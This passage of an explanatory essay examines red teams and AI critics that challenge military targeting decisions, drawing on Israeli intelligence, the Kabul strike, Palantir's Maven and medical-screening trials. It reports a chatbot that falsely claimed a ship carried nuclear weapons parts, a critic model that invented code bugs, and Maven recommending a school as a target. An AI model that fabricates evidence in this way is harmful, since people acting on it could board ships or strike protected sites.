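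Israeli military intelligence has one of the oldest permanent bodies of this kind. It set up the unit after the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when analysts had been too sure that Egypt and Syria would not fight. The unit's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to a 2007 account by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, the unit's experienced officers criticised the division's assessments, wrote papers arguing for the opposite conclusions, and could send them directly to senior decision-makers.

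After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli news organisations reported that in the preceding weeks the unit's head had sent out several written warnings challenging the prevailing belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war. The leadership did not change its assessment.

The warnings show that an appointed challenger can be right when most analysts are wrong, but that this achieves little if the people in charge are free to disregard the challenger. Dismissing the warnings may have been a failure of judgement, but that is hard to know without a count of the unit's other warnings. If a unit writes twenty contrary papers a year and is right about a major threat once in five years, 99 of every 100 papers will be wrong, and a commander who has read dozens of them will find it hard to recognise the one that matters. The unit also challenged broad assessments of an enemy's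 intentions, which is very different from checking whether one building is a clinic.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. He recommended ways to counter it in the rooms where staff direct strikes, including a red team, a person or group assigned to challenge what everyone else believes. In its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, the Pentagon committed to addressing the cognitive biases that lead to misidentified targets and to using red teams more widely.

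A red team in the room has an advantage over the Israeli unit because it can object to a particular target before the strike. But it also sees the same video and works under the same commander and time pressure as the people it has to challenge. The Pentagon later cut its civilian-harm staff, removing many of the people who could have put the plan into practice, so there was little time to see whether it worked.

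Neither Israeli military intelligence nor the Pentagon appears to have published a detection rate or a false-rejection rate for its challengers. Even without knowing the truth about every target, a command could usefully count how many nominations its red team examined, how many it objected to, and how many of those objections changed the decision. If no objection changed a decision in a year, the red team could not have prevented any wrongful strikes that year.

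### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that check for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already, but nobody has published how many, how many of the flagged targets were wrong, or how many errors got through. Palantir has a commercial reason to stress the feature, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection.

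The same system would both propose targets and check them. According to Torpey, officers entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. To catch that error, the new functions would have had to search beyond the target database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against such public services and send anomalies to people.

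Such a search would work less well where maps are out of date or where armed groups use buildings that are still listed as schools. False alarms also matter more when the software runs on every target. If it flagged 80 of 100 wrong nominations and 20 per cent of 900 correct ones, staff would receive 260 alerts, about seven in ten of them false. Checking each alert for ten minutes would take 43 hours, and analysts under pressure might start to dismiss alerts unread.

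Other AI critics have been tested more openly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model to criticise computer code and tested it partly on bugs that people had deliberately inserted. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. Current models are far more capable, but a critic that lists more objections will still usually raise more false ones.

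A false objection can lead a command to drop a legitimate target, and invented evidence can do more harm. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely claimed that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the American military nearly boarded the ship. An AI critic that invented a document showing that a clinic had closed could make a working clinic look like a legitimate target.

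People may catch more errors when two AI advisers argue against each other. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19, after hearing from AI advisers. Accuracy was about ten percentage points higher among people who heard two advisers argue opposite sides than among those who heard a single adviser argue one side. A targeting system that presents arguments for a nomination would similarly need to give a critic equal space on the screen. But both advisers in the experiment could draw on evidence about the claims, whereas neither side would have much evidence about a building that nobody has looked inside.

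How the critic presents its findings also affects how much people rely on it. In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI assistant that helped people check facts in another AI's answers. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found.

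The strongest results from real work again come from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial of nearly 106,000 women compared ordinary double reading with a system that used software to sort mammograms by risk and mark suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed a detection rate of 80.5 per cent with the software and 73.8 per cent with ordinary double reading. About 1.5 per cent of healthy women were wrongly called back in both groups, and the software group required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

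MASAI shows that software can improve detection without raising more false alarms, even compared with two human readers. The researchers could measure this because missed cancers usually come to light within a couple of years. Developers could also train the software on huge numbers of images with known outcomes. Armed forces have no comparable record of correct and wrong targets, and an enemy may disguise what the software is meant to detect.

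Doctors may also come to depend on AI help. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, because the study did not assign doctors at random. An earlier British study by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, published in 2004, found that people reading mammograms with software were less likely to notice cancers it had failed to mark than people reading the same images without it.

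The same reaction could cancel out the benefit of a targeting critic. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of 100 wrong nominations, and the software correctly flags 50 of the 100. If the reviewer acts on every flag and still catches 60 per cent of the other 50 errors, the total rises to 80. But if the reviewer is less careful when there is no flag and catches only 20 per cent of those 50, the total falls back to 60. The additional missed errors would be concentrated among those the software cannot detect, such as a change of use that no database or map has recorded.

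Some Central Command staff reportedly expected such flags from Maven before it could produce them, and more may rely on them now. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the software should show the reviewer the map listing or the analyst's old note without giving a verdict on the target. When the software finds nothing, it could list the sources it searched, with their dates, and those it could not reach, so the reviewer knows which checks remain.
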